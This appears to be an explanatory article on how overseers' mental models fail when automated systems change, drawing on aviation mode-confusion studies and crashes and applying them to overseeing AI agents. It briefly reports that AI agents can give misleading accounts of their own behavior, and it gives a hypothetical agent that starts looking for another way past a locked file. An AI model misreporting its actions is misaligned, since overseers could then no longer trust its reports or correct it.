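# How human overseers lose track of AI systems whose behavior changes

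## What an overseer needs to know about a machine that changes

Human oversight of automation means making a person responsible for monitoring a machine as it works and stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, and plant operators do it with the controllers that run reactors and refineries. Office workers and programmers have recently begun to do it with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Anyone with this responsibility is an overseer, though the usual word in cockpits and plants is operator.

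No overseer can watch everything, so overseers rely on a mental model of what the system does, when to trust it and what it will do next. Even a competent and attentive overseer's mental model can be wrong. The machine may have switched modes without the overseer realizing it, which researchers call mode confusion. Or someone may have altered the machine, so that a previously accurate mental model is now out of date.

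### The machine acts and the person supervises

Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directives, leaves them to work out the detailed actions, and gets back a summary of the results. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives a strict definition and a looser one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then, and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by repeatedly reading its sensors and acting on the process, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. The looser sense also includes a computer that turns a command into detailed actions without checking the result. Because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, they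 may be unable to tell whether it is checking the result.

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who notices a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. The operator needs to know almost nothing about the relays behind the button. Supervising a more complex system requires more knowledge, and they describe it as a cycle of five steps: the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it while making small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience in order to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting happen at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only at long ones. A change to the machine disrupts this slower loop because the supervisor then plans for the new machine using lessons learned from the old one.

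In 1984, the person supervising a machine was also the person most likely to change its behavior. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, suggested thinking of supervised machines as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots", and reprogramming them was one of the supervisor's jobs. With a commercial AI system, someone other than the user does most of the reprogramming.

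Supervising automation also changes the work. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe pilots of automated aircraft as system managers who fly by instructing the automation and intervene when the plan has to change or something unforeseen happens. Earl Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, wrote that physical work decreases while planning, choosing and monitoring increase, and he thought the same was probably true in nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing.

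### Three questions from the cockpit

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a highly automated aircraft. The pilots liked the airplane but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's cockpit observations became known for three questions that pilots asked about the automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

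Accounts of the list differ slightly. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, credit Wiener with a fourth question, "how did I get here", which is close to asking why. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, add paraphrased complaints from pilots, including "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

An overseer can answer the first question, at least in part, from a display. Answering the second requires some grasp of the machine's logic. The third is about the future, so answering it requires a model of the machine, either in a computer or in somebody's head. Sheridan and Hennessy consider the ability to predict the consequences of an action, whether the person or the automatic controller starts it, fundamental to the notion of control. They define a mental model as an internal representation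 of a system in the mind of an operator, designer or researcher. Operators need one, they argue, because training cannot cover the right action for every circumstance. When the procedures don't cover a situation, operators have to infer what to do from what they believe about how the system works.

According to Sheridan, a person who does not understand a process can presumably control it only by actual trial and error. Understanding the process lets a person test an action mentally first and reject a bad one without suffering its consequences.

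The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 illustrates the difference. The crew did not know that their Boeing 737 MAX carried MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. As Barshi and colleagues explain, other automatic systems on the aircraft could move the stabilizer too. If the autopilot was driving the nose down, pulling back on the control column tripped a switch that stopped the stabilizer's motor. While MCAS was active, it disabled that switch, so the same pull did not stop the motor. A designer with the logic diagram could predict both outcomes, but a pilot who did not know which system was at work could not answer "what is it doing now" or "what will it do next".

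The captain nevertheless kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations of MCAS, each time using a thumb switch to restore the stabilizer. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. As far as the published cockpit transcript shows, the captain never said what he had been doing. His flying looks like the trial-and-error control that Sheridan described. It worked for a while, but because he could not explain what the machine was doing, he had little to tell the first officer.

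### A simplified picture, and how to test it

A mental model does not have to be complete, and for most modern systems it could not be. The diagrams that specify an airliner's automatic flight logic run to dozens of pages, and Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, doubt that even the engineers who created the logic can easily understand all of it. Pilots apparently get by with simplified models, and Hutchins and colleagues think they should use them. Barshi and colleagues describe how the designers' idea becomes a working machine, the displays and manuals present a simplified account of that machine, and the user simplifies the account further. The user's version then decays with time and lack of practice.

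A mental model should be judged by how well it predicts in the situations that matter. Sheridan distinguished knowledge from calibration, which are easy to confuse. By knowledge he meant how specific a person's expectations are, whether or not they are true. He measured it as the drop in entropy, or uncertainty, from having no expectation to having the one the person holds. Calibration is how well those expectations match the truth.

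An invented case shows how the two come apart. Suppose an AI agent that finds a file locked can do one of four things: stop and ask, try again, look for another way in, or give up. An overseer with no idea which to expect has an uncertainty of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An overseer who is certain that the agent will stop and ask has no uncertainty left, and therefore 2 bits of knowledge. Now the developer updates the agent, and it starts looking for another way in. The overseer has heard nothing and still has 2 bits of knowledge. What has collapsed is calibration. One of Sheridan's measures of the mismatch is the relative entropy

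C = Σ q log₂ (q / p)

where p is the probability that the person gives to each outcome, q is the true probability, and a larger C means a worse match. Before the update C was zero. Afterwards it is infinite, because the overseer gave no chance at all to something that now happens every time. Sheridan points out that an expectation of exactly zero is also one that no amount of evidence can shift under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Had the overseer allowed one chance in ten for another way in, and nine in ten for stopping to ask, C would now be about 3.3 bits. The price of that caution would have been less knowledge at the start, about 1.5 bits. The loss of calibration leaves no trace in how sure the person feels.

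An operator's mental model is harder to measure than the formula suggests. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that people often cannot describe their own mental model, and that their actions may contradict the description they give. They propose asking operators instead to predict how likely each system response is for each possible action. Scoring those predictions against what happens shows how well operators understand the system and how well they judge their own understanding. The US Weather Service had by then collected such forecasts for some 15 years and given its forecasters modest feedback on them. A good score shows only that the operator understood the system as it was during the test.

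Sheridan and Hennessy's claims about trust depend on the same condition. They expect an operator's trust to become more appropriate over time if the system gives reasonable feedback. They also list a good past record as one reason operators intervene too rarely. Together, these claims suggest that a change is most dangerous when the overseer is experienced and the system has earned its good reputation, at least until the new behavior becomes visible.

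### Where an AI system can change

Software changes caused trouble for operators well before AI agents. When Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use at once. The 135 pilots who replied sent in 54 reports about data entry, many of them describing entries the computer rejected because the required format differed between versions. This happened most often when pilots tried to enter a new altitude restriction during the approach, frequently under time pressure, and in some cases it contributed to the aircraft straying from its assigned altitude. The computer displayed "Invalid Entry", which pilots said did not help them find the right format.

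That was one program in three versions. An AI system in use is made up of parts, and different people can change different parts at any time.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | What an overseer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds | The developer; also an organization that trains its own copy further | A new version name, if the interface shows one |
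| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's text | The developer in its own apps; the deploying organization in products it builds | Usually nothing, except for whoever wrote the prompt |
| Settings | For example reasoning effort, the amount of computation the model spends before answering | The user, the organization, or the developer by way of the default | A selector, where there is one; a new default is easy to miss |
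| Tools and permissions | The programs and data an agent can reach, and what it may do without asking | The user and the organization; the maker of a tool can also alter the tool | Permission settings and approval requests, but rarely changes inside a tool |
| Routing | The rule or program that assigns each request to one of several models | The developer or the organization | The name of the model that answered, if the interface gives it |
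| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions that the system feeds into later ones | The system itself, in the course of use; often the user, by editing or deleting | The saved notes, if the product displays them and the user looks |
| Safety filters | Separate checks that block or divert requests and answers | The developer; organizations can add their own | A refusal or a warning, but seldom the rule behind it |

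People who talk about "a new model" usually mean the first row. Everything below it can change while the product's name and the weights stay the same. These changes can matter just as much to an overseer. An agent that gains permission to send email needs closer watching than before, even if its answers to questions are identical. Memory is unusual because it builds up with use, without anyone having to decide on the change. Two colleagues with the same product may therefore be supervising systems that behave differently, which makes one's experience a poorer guide for the other.

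The last column mostly concerns seeing *that* something changed. Wiener's "why" remains unanswered, because a version name does not show which tasks the new version handles differently, and a refusal may come from a tighter filter, new weights or an edited system prompt. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the question often goes unanswered even when nothing has changed. To follow an agent, an overseer has to keep up with its written reasoning, plans, tool calls and exchanges with other components, all produced quickly and spread over parts that can themselves change or disappear. In practice, it can be impossible to tell why an agent chose a tool or altered its plan. Asking the agent is unreliable, since agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior.

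### Three kinds of overseer

Who needs an accurate picture of the system depends on what there is to oversee. The **user** puts the system to work on a task and is usually also its first overseer. Mitchell and colleagues center their argument on this double role, in which the same person pursues a goal with the agent, approves its actions, checks its results and tries to foresee the harm it might do. A user typically sees one session at a time and can compare today's behavior with last week's only from memory or saved transcripts.

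The **deployer** is the organization that puts the system into use, such as a hospital, a bank or a software firm. It can write the system prompt, set the permissions and, where the supplier allows, choose the version. It can also keep records across many users and rerun the same test cases after a change, so it may notice a shift too small or too rare to stand out in a single session.

The **developer's monitoring staff** watch for misuse and unwanted behavior across many customers, or among the agents the developer runs for its own work. They are the best placed to hear about new weights or a new filter, but they can know about a change without knowing all its effects. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that even a designer's model of a system may not match it, because the parts can combine in ways the designer did not anticipate. The staff also know much less than a nurse or a loan officer about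 what a wrong answer would look like in that person's work.

Mitchell and colleagues hold that oversight should be a joint effort of developers, deployers and users, and that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. If so, it falls on the people who see the least of the layers in the table. But all three groups act on an understanding they formed from an earlier state of the system. When does that understanding stop being accurate, and what helps them find out in time?

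## Mode confusion and automation surprise in cockpits and control rooms

An overseer's mental model can fail even when nobody has altered the machine, if the machine switches to a mode in which the same input or situation produces different behavior. *Do You Know What Mode You're In* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" and starts a film. When the phone rings, the viewer presses "mute", but the sound continues because mute is a television command and doesn't work in VCR mode. The remote has no display and its buttons look the same in every mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

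Pilots have the same problem with many more modes. The flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, offers at least five ways of changing altitude. It also switches from some modes to others without the pilot touching anything.

### Error, confusion and surprise

A **mode error** is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the machine is in another. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, describes a fatal example. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent path of about three degrees, but the active autopilot mode treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a three-degree path requires a descent rate of roughly 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft was descending about four times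 too fast. It crashed several miles short of the runway.

Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit of that period in which pilots entered both kinds of target through the same display. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" looked almost identical on it, though nobody would confuse them in speech. The pilot had to check a mode indication to know which one the number meant.

**Mode confusion** is a false belief about which mode the machine is in or what that mode does, whether or not anyone acts on it. On the Boeing 737-300, the autothrottle, which moves the throttles automatically, advances them to takeoff thrust at the start of the takeoff roll. Up to 64 knots, it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. Above that speed, they stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who thinks the throttles will always stay back when pulled back can hold that belief for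 an entire career without harm, as long as they never have to abandon a takeoff below 64 knots with the autothrottle on.

An **automation surprise** occurs when an operator notices that the automation is not doing what they expected. One 737-300 crew told Sarter and Woods that air traffic control had them level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they left 31,000 feet in the computer as the cruising altitude. The aircraft then flew level past the point where the programmed descent should have begun. By the time the crew had worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. The dive triggered an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

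In that case the crew misunderstood the descent well before anything looked wrong. The delay can be much longer. Olson notes that a navigation entry made before the aircraft leaves the gate may have no effect until hours into the flight. The surprise is the crew's first chance to recover, so the earlier it comes, the better. Woods and Sarter found that it tends to come late. Crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, such as when it flew through an altitude where they expected it to level off, and seldom from the displays that showed what the automation was doing.

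Researchers do not always distinguish between mode confusion, mode error and automation surprise. Andre and Degani call "automation surprise" ill-defined, and Olson uses it for both the pilot's failure to track the automation and what follows from that failure. The narrower meanings are useful because each problem can occur without the others. For example, a pilot can be confused without doing anything wrong, or make a mode error that nobody notices.

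### How a climb can change without a command

In all the examples so far, the operator had pressed or entered something. Uncommanded mode transitions, in which the machine changes mode without an immediately preceding instruction, are more troublesome. The one that 737-300 pilots mentioned most often to Sarter and Woods is the change from vertical speed mode to level change mode.

In vertical speed mode, the pilot selects a rate of climb or descent and the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold it. The aircraft then maintains its airspeed only if the engines can provide the thrust required. In level change mode, the autopilot instead uses the nose to hold the airspeed, while the engines run at climb thrust on the way up or at idle on the way down. The rate of climb or descent varies as a result.

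Suppose a heavily loaded aircraft is climbing at 250 knots and the pilot has selected a climb rate of 3,000 feet per minute (the figures are only for illustration). At first the engines can sustain both. They produce less thrust in the thinner air higher up, but the autopilot keeps the nose high to maintain the selected climb rate, so the aircraft slows down. When the airspeed falls below the permitted range, the software switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode. The autopilot no longer follows the selected climb rate. It lowers the nose to regain speed, and the climb may slow to 1,000 feet per minute or less.

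The same logic applies in reverse when a descent is too steep. As the airspeed rises towards its upper limit, the mode changes and the nose comes up, making the descent less steep.

Without the transition, an autopilot holding a rate of climb the aircraft could not sustain could slow it until the wings stalled. But the pilot may have promised a controller to reach a certain altitude by a certain point, and the aircraft may not get there at the new climb rate.

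The pilot has not pressed a button, so nothing they did reminds them to check the mode. The mode annunciator, a small area of the display that also shows the aircraft's attitude, now shows a different abbreviation. The airspeed and vertical speed readings also change, but they do that throughout a climb. A pilot who knows that the transition is likely will look at the annunciator at the right moment. Other pilots may first notice the automation surprise itself, when the aircraft climbs much more slowly than they asked.

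### What pilots of the 737-300 reported

The Sarter and Woods survey that revealed the rejected data entries went to 887 pilots of the 737-300, and 135 of them, or 15%, replied. The respondents were experienced, with an average of 944 hours on the 737-300 and more than 7,700 hours in all. Sarter and Woods reused two statements that Wiener had put to pilots of the Boeing 757, then asked the respondents to describe in detail the incidents behind their answers.

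About two-thirds of the pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Both answers were much less common among pilots who had flown another "glass cockpit" aircraft, one with computer-driven screens in place of most dials. Among the 104 pilots who had not, 72% reported surprises and 54% reported gaps in their understanding, compared with 42% and 11% of the 19 who had. The second group is small, and the 11% reflects only what those pilots believed about their own knowledge.

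Apart from those about data entry, most of the incident accounts involved pilots losing track of what the system was doing or about to do.

| What the reports concerned | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How vertical navigation, the mode that flies a programmed climb or descent, calculates its path | 38 | The aircraft reaches the start of the descent and stays level |
| Uncommanded mode transitions | 28 | Vertical speed mode changes to level change |
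| Rarely used features | 14 | A function for arriving at a point at a set time |
| Which target values are active | 10 | An altitude set on one panel overrides the one in the computer |
| Too many methods for one task | 10 | The pilot has to learn them all and choose among them in flight |
| Entries that do not carry over | 9 | A lower cruising speed leaves the old, faster descent speed in place, so the aircraft accelerates as it starts down |
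| Leaving the automatic approach mode | 6 | A controller orders a turn and the mode will not disengage |
| Partial failures | 3 | Pilots cannot tell which functions still work |

People who have been surprised are more likely to return a questionnaire that asks for stories about surprises, so these counts are a poor guide to how often surprises happen, but better evidence of the forms they take.

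Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 across fifteen training sessions in a simulator that did not move. Crews struggled at first with basics such as the format for entering data, but soon mastered them. In the last three sessions, their mistakes and questions concerned how the parts of the system worked together, and the problems matched those that working pilots had reported. One was that the system automatically changes to altitude hold when the aircraft levels off. Pilots had to learn that selecting a new altitude would then do nothing until they engaged a climb mode again.

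Some pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaved during a normal takeoff but had difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person has but fails to use when it matters. Pairing trainees with unequal experience made things worse. In six of the ten crews, only one pilot had flown a glass cockpit before. That pilot often had to wait while the other caught up on basics, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions to avoid slowing the training.

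### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Surveys cannot reveal gaps in knowledge that pilots have never noticed, so Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had line experience with the 737-300, averaging just over 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers designed the flight around the problems from the survey. They made some of these problems happen and asked about others during quiet stretches, without stopping the simulation.

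Of the 20 pilots, fewer than six had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but more than fourteen had trouble with each of seven less ordinary tasks, including aborting a takeoff. When asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on, sixteen described a procedure that left it connected. Three of the sixteen realized their mistake when the researchers mentioned disconnecting it, and two others thought they might hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. The other four pilots gave the right answer at once, though one of them believed disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left it on.

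The automatic approach mode, which follows radio beams down to the runway, caused similar trouble. The researchers asked pilots how they would leave it if a controller suddenly told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic. Only three of the 20 pilots could name all three actions that would have worked, and seven knew of none. Fourteen suggested at least one action that would have had no effect, such as pressing the approach button a second time. With another aircraft nearby, pilots would have no time to find a working action by trial and error.

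At about 3,000 feet, the researchers also switched off the radio beam that gives the descent path. The pointer for that beam and the guidance bars disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to realize that anything was wrong. Just over half could say what losing the signal meant for the rest of the approach.

Pilots also had to predict what the automation would do next. Only one of the 20 could give the full sequence of mode indications for a takeoff. Eleven could not say what happens when a pilot demands too fast a climb in vertical speed mode, the protective change described above, which can alter the flight path without a command. All six trainees missed this question, as did five of the fourteen experienced pilots, so experience helped a good deal but did not guarantee that a pilot knew about the change.

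Several pilots were surprised by their own answers. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods saw signs that pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because pilots get by with a few familiar modes and rarely face situations that would expose a gap. Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than the survey answers would have indicated, particularly among pilots with line experience.

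These results do not show how often real flights go wrong. The researchers chose situations in which they expected difficulty, and pilots may act differently in a real emergency than they say they would in a hypothetical one. Woods and Sarter accept that such breakdowns happen occasionally in ordinary flying and usually have no serious consequences, largely because pilots and airlines learn to work around the awkward parts of the automation.

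A later, larger test had similar but more varied results. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% for one event to 86% for another. This suggests that a pilot's mental model is accurate for some modes and weak for others, so a good explanation of one mode is little evidence that the pilot understands another.

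In 1996, a US Federal Aviation Administration team found that pilots were frequently unaware of the active mode and of where the aircraft was heading, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2006). Sarter and Woods were on that team, so its findings are not an independent check on theirs.

### The Airbus A320 and the crash at Bangalore

The 737-300 and the 757 belonged to an early generation of glass cockpits with a similar design philosophy, so the problems might have been specific to them. Woods and Sarter then studied the A320, whose automation could do more on its own and had more authority over the flight. They collected accounts of surprises from its pilots, then observed pilots in a full simulated mission, and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred.

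The kind of error appeared to change. With simpler devices, a mode error was usually one of commission, in which somebody did the wrong thing, as the viewer with the remote did. When the automation itself starts long sequences of actions, the typical error is one of omission, in which the pilot fails to step in. Olson reports the same shift for automated cockpits in general. His example is flight computers that delete every altitude restriction in the descent when the pilot selects a different runway. The deletion is reasonable because the restrictions may no longer apply, but pilots do not expect it and often fail to notice. They tend to check the displays for what they believe should be there, which does little to help them catch changes nobody told them about.

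An A320 crash on approach to Bangalore in 1990 shows that a small input can have serious consequences. According to Sarter and Woods, who reconstructed the crash from reports of the flight data, the aircraft was in a mode called open descent. In this mode, the engines go to idle, the autopilot lowers the nose to hold the selected speed, and the automation ignores any altitude restrictions the crew has programmed. Open descent is sensible for coming down from high altitude but dangerous close to the ground.

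That aircraft could enter open descent in at least three ways. A pilot could select it deliberately by setting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob also triggered it if the aircraft was in expedite mode. And if the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target altitude, the pilot could trigger it just by selecting a lower altitude, without pulling a knob.

The last route contributed to the accident. A pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realizing that the aircraft was already within those 200 feet. The same selection moments earlier would not have changed the mode. Sarter and Woods suggest that he may not have looked closely at the annunciator because he expected no change. The throttles went to idle, and the aircraft descended at an excessive rate to maintain its speed. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened. Jet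 engines take several seconds to build thrust from idle, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

Claims about what the pilot knew and where he looked are inferences from the aircraft's behavior. *Aviation Week* reported in June 1990 that the crew had "improperly configured the aircraft", while Sarter and Woods attribute the same events to a trap in the design. This disagreement runs through the field. On either reading, the crew noticed the problem too late to recover.

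Early warning does not guarantee a recovery either. Olson recounts that the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya in April 1994 accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-up while the pilots pushed to continue down. They knew something was wrong but could not work out what, and they could not override the autopilot of that time by pushing against it. The nose rose to 52 degrees and the airspeed fell to 78 knots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, before the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 people and seriously injured seven.

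### Three conditions, and a test outside the cockpit

From all these studies, Woods and Sarter conclude that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction
- the operator's mental model has gaps about how the machine works in different situations
- the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

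The change from vertical speed mode to level change mode can meet all of these conditions. At Bangalore, a pilot gave an instruction just before the mode changed, but the instruction was about altitude and the mode change was a side effect. This is close enough to the first condition to be just as dangerous.

The conditions also reinforce one another. If a display barely shows a mode change, a pilot who misses the change doesn't learn from it and starts the next flight with the same gap in their mental model. Pilots may also miss information that is on the display. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

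Nothing in the list is specific to aircraft. Woods and Sarter report the same patterns in studies of physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care, including automatic controllers for intravenous infusions during heart surgery. Studies in operating rooms also found that some physicians overestimated how well they understood their devices. However, Woods took part in much of that research, so some of the similarity may come from looking at both fields in the same way.

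Andre and Degani describe a more detailed case involving an ordinary car. Degani was driving on a highway in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no light to show that it was engaged. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy intersection. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down, but when the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control began controlling the speed again and the car surged forward. Degani lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which luckily was empty.

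To find out why, Andre and Degani mapped the system's states and the events that move it between them. Almost every transition followed something the driver did with a switch or pedal. The exception was the one that caught Degani, when the cruise control takes over again as the speed falls to the stored value. They then compared two states. In one, the driver has switched on the cruise control but has never set a speed. In the other, the driver has set a speed and is overriding it with the gas pedal. In both, the driver controls the car and the switches look the same. If the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing in the first state, but in the second the cruise control takes over at 40.

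The car acted without an immediate command and gave no sign that it was about to, so the first and third of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present. The second, a gap in the driver's knowledge of the system, was not necessary. Even if Degani had known every state and transition by heart, the controls in front of him would not have shown which of the two states the system was in. He could have known only by remembering that he had pressed a button ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani deliberately leave memory out of their analysis because they think a driver should be able to read the system's state from a display. Under that requirement, better knowledge of how the cruise control works would not have been enough to prevent the surprise.

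## Inattention or poor design: two explanations of automation surprise

Degani had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and the car had no light to remind him. Researchers disagree about which of these facts matters more. Some focus on the person's attention, which they think drifts from a machine that has long worked well. Others focus on how anyone makes sense of a complicated machine that shows little of what it is doing.

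### The complacency account

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat the problem mainly as one of attention. Complacency, in their sense, is poor monitoring of a machine that the operator trusts too much. Automation bias is the related habit of using the machine's output as a shortcut, in place of looking for information and weighing it. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, reject this explanation, but they set out its steps roughly as follows:

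1. The automation works, and nothing contradicts the operator's belief that it will go on working.
2. The longer this lasts, the more complacent the operator is likely to become. Psychologists call this learned carelessness.
3. The operator then gives the automation less attention, or looks at its displays without taking them in.
4. The operator loses track of the situation and is caught out when the automation does something unexpected.

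The third step raises the question of how much attention is enough. Parasuraman and Manzey assume there is an optimal way to divide attention, and that an observer can judge the operator against it. This standard matters because someone with three jobs cannot watch one gauge all the time. Even a person who divides their attention optimally will miss some faults, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

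Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and persists despite training and instructions. If they are right, telling overseers to concentrate harder will achieve little.

### A machine that fails at a steady rate

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether a machine's consistency makes people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that the attitude hardens if the device is the same each time they encounter it again. They therefore predicted that people would monitor a machine with constant reliability less well than one whose reliability kept changing, and that the gap would grow with time.

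Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a target centered and moving fuel between tanks. For the third, the computer monitored four gauges and corrected any fault it detected. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers warned participants that the computer was not completely reliable, but told them to focus on the other two tasks.

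In the constant group, the computer missed two of the 16 faults in every block for half the participants and seven for the other half. In the variable group, the number it missed alternated between two and seven from block to block. After ten blocks, the researchers switched off the automatic detection for the last two.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the variable group caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The constant group improved once the automatic detection stopped, but it never caught up. The two groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the variable group had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges. But the result depended on competing work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that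 people who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

In this experiment, overseers stayed more alert when the machine's behavior varied. The variation was not shown on the screen, so participants could learn about it only from the failures they noticed, which came several times an hour. The experiment did not test whether a visible change of mode or software version would have the same effect, or whether people would stay alert to a machine that fails once a year.

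In the constant group, participants whose computer missed seven of 16 faults did no better than those whose computer missed two. If reliability causes complacency, those with the less reliable computer should have done better. Constancy seems to have mattered more than reliability, but with only about six people in each half of the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

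The display may have contributed too. A green "OK" light stayed on whenever the computer missed a fault, falsely indicating that nothing was wrong. Both groups saw the same light, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but it may help explain why people missed faults at all.

### The sensemaking account

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, argue that complex logic and opaque displays leave every pilot's mental model incomplete. Pilots therefore work from a frame, a plausible explanation of the situation that links what they have noticed. The frame creates expectations that guide where pilots look and how they interpret what they see. Information that fits strengthens the frame, and people often explain away small discrepancies. Pilots are surprised when something clearly does not fit. They then have to question the frame and perhaps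 find another, which Rankin and colleagues call re-framing.

On this account, an attentive pilot can still be badly wrong. In one case, a first officer alone in the cockpit saw a fuel imbalance warning. One wing tank held 600 kilograms less than the other, so the first officer concluded that fuel was leaking and took out the leak checklist. The captain returned and agreed. The checklist included steps for ruling out other causes, but the crew looked for evidence of a leak and shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged valve in the pipework between the tanks. The crew never noticed that the fuller tank still held as much fuel as it had before takeoff.

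Rankin and colleagues collected 48 such surprises by interviewing 20 airline pilots, 14 of whom were instructors or examiners. The most common difficulty was too much or conflicting information. One crew received a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed, although every airspeed indicator in the cockpit showed the same speed. The captain estimated that they spent three or four minutes trying to work out why. Then the autothrottle added power during the descent and the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the automation and flew by hand, still without knowing what was wrong. Several pilots described giving up on an explanation and taking over like this, but they found it hard to know when to do it. Taking over too early can make things worse, and some advised waiting first.

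The interviews show how the theory would apply to real flights, but they do not test it, because Rankin and colleagues analyzed every case in terms of frames from the start. They acknowledge that their general findings need further validation. An experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, which Rankin and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. Pilots quickly recognized and handled abnormal events in familiar training scenarios, but when similar events occurred in a different context, they failed to recognize them and recall the right response. This looks like the inert knowledge that Sarter saw in trainees.

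Dekker and Woods both think the problem arises from the interaction between the person and the machine, not from the person alone. Their view fits the three conditions for surprise that Woods and Sarter identified, two of which concern the machine. It also fits the complacency experiment, since a person who has settled on an expectation about the computer will look at the gauges less.

### What 200 pilots remembered

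De Boer and Dekker tried to decide between the two accounts with a questionnaire, which 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands returned. It asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 pilots reported an event. From the survey, De Boer and Dekker estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, and one serious enough to report about every three years. The aircraft did not enter an undesired state in 90% of the events, but one event damaged the aircraft.

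De Boer and Dekker derived a different prediction from each account on three points.

| Question | Complacency account | Sensemaking account | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce trust? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% chose 4 or more on a six-point scale of lost trust |
| Who or what discovered it? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves; 7% credited an alert and 5% the other pilot |
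| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of system knowledge |

They conclude that the sensemaking account fits better on all three, but the answers do not support so clear a verdict.

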